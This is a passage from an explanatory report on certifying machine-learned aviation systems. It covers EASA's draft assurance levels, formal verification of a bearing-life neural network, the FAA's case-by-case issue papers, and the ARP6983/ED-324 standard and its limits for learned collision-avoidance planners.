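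Outside the ODD, the draft relies on boundaries and safeguards. At Level 3A, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert, so they cannot help if the system does not recognise the danger. At Level 3B, nobody is involved, and a separate oversight system does the monitoring a human would otherwise do. That system would have the same limits as run-time assurance.

The draft also proposes letting EASA reduce an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system has a demonstrable *net safety benefit*, meaning that it makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system could go below a minimum level. To support a claim of net safety benefit, developers could run the system in "shadow operations", which collect real-world data before anyone relies on the system.

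### Formal methods on a bearing-life estimator

EASA has also examined formal proof in ForMuLA, a project with Collins Aerospace. EASA reports that the team applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The team demonstrated ways to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, along with statistical methods for assessing data quality, and published its report in April 2023.

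Suppose the network predicts 400 hours of remaining life from a set of vibration readings. A robustness proof could show that errors of up to 1% in those readings never move the estimate below 380 or above 420 hours. To verify intended behaviour, engineers might prove that stronger vibration never increases the estimate.

Working with a real industrial network, the team concluded that formal methods can support several of EASA's certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks and inputs with many dimensions.

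A network that estimates bearing life for maintenance on the ground is still very different from a learned planner. A wrong estimate does not immediately change the network's next input, but a planner's mistake does, so a planner's safety proof has to cover the closed loop. Robustness is also less meaningful for a planner, because its advice has to change abruptly at decision boundaries, whereas an estimate of bearing life should change gradually.

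### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of a general framework. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it asks developers to use existing processes wherever these work, and to begin with functions that can do little harm. It also distinguishes *learned* systems, which stay fixed after training, from *learning* systems, which continue to change. The first approvals will be for learned systems only.

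Applicants settle new questions with the FAA through *issue papers*, which record how a particular design can meet the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. In this function, a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation, just as the ACAS Xu networks replace a large table.

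Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and procedure, and test results. The two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the agreement applies to several FAA equipment standards. However, the function is at Level D, because a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, and following one would normally waste some fuel, not endanger the aircraft. The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the existing process, but it doesn't establish what the FAA would require of a policy that prevents collisions.

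The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained network it wants to see evidence for:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the network behaves inside and outside its ODD
- how large its errors are likely to be on new inputs
- how confident one can be in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input affects the output
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs

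Formal verification could help most in assessing the effect of small input changes, since a verifier can prove a limit on that effect for a whole region of inputs. The FAA's definition of *unintended behaviour* also matters for new situations, because it includes any output the network gives for an input outside its ODD. A sensible-looking advisory there therefore does not count as evidence that the system works as intended.

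All six properties relate the network's inputs to its outputs, so a planner's developers would also need to supply closed-loop evidence in the safety assessment of the whole system.

### The joint standard

An international committee is writing a common standard that could make it easier for both authorities to accept the same evidence. The American body SAE International calls it ARP6983, and its European partner EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. At that time, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

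The first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, and it is limited to functions up to Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for Levels A and B.

The committee treats a finished network as software that is either correct or incorrect, but a correct network can still make a permitted number of errors. Suppose a network must find the runway in at least 99% of images. It meets the requirement if it succeeds in 99.2%. The engineers then have to show that the aircraft stays safe when the network misses the runway in the other 0.8%, for example because another sensor finds it.

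EASA worries mainly that the draft may arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. Formal verification could have a larger role under the FAA's approach, because it analyses the network itself, regardless of how the developers produced it.

How the first edition applies to a learned planner depends on how the planner was trained. A network that copies a collision-avoidance table learns from given answers before deployment, so its training method fits the edition. Its criticality is probably too high, because manufacturers develop the software for TCAS II, the existing collision-avoidance system, to Level B. EASA's proposed credit for a net safety benefit might lower such a function to Level C, if EASA adopts the credit and the function qualifies.

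The standard does not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning at any level. The committee plans to cover this method in a second edition, and EUROCAE lists a study of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

### Approvals so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have approved a learned planner for a safety-critical airborne function. Learned agents flew the X-62A in experimental flights, but with a safety pilot aboard and a separate system that could disengage them, so those flights did not amount to such an approval.

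The learned functions closest to approval mostly handle perception or warnings. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reports that the first European candidate was a system that warns crews when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by one that detects other air traffic. Neither system chooses the aircraft's path. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

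ACAS Xa, which European rules already allow on large aircraft, is closer to a planner because a computer optimised its policy. But that policy is still a lookup table. Engineers can inspect any entry, store the same table on every aircraft and check that it has not changed. A neural network can also be fixed and checked for changes, but it gives answers at every point between the table's grid points too, and its developers would have to justify those answers.
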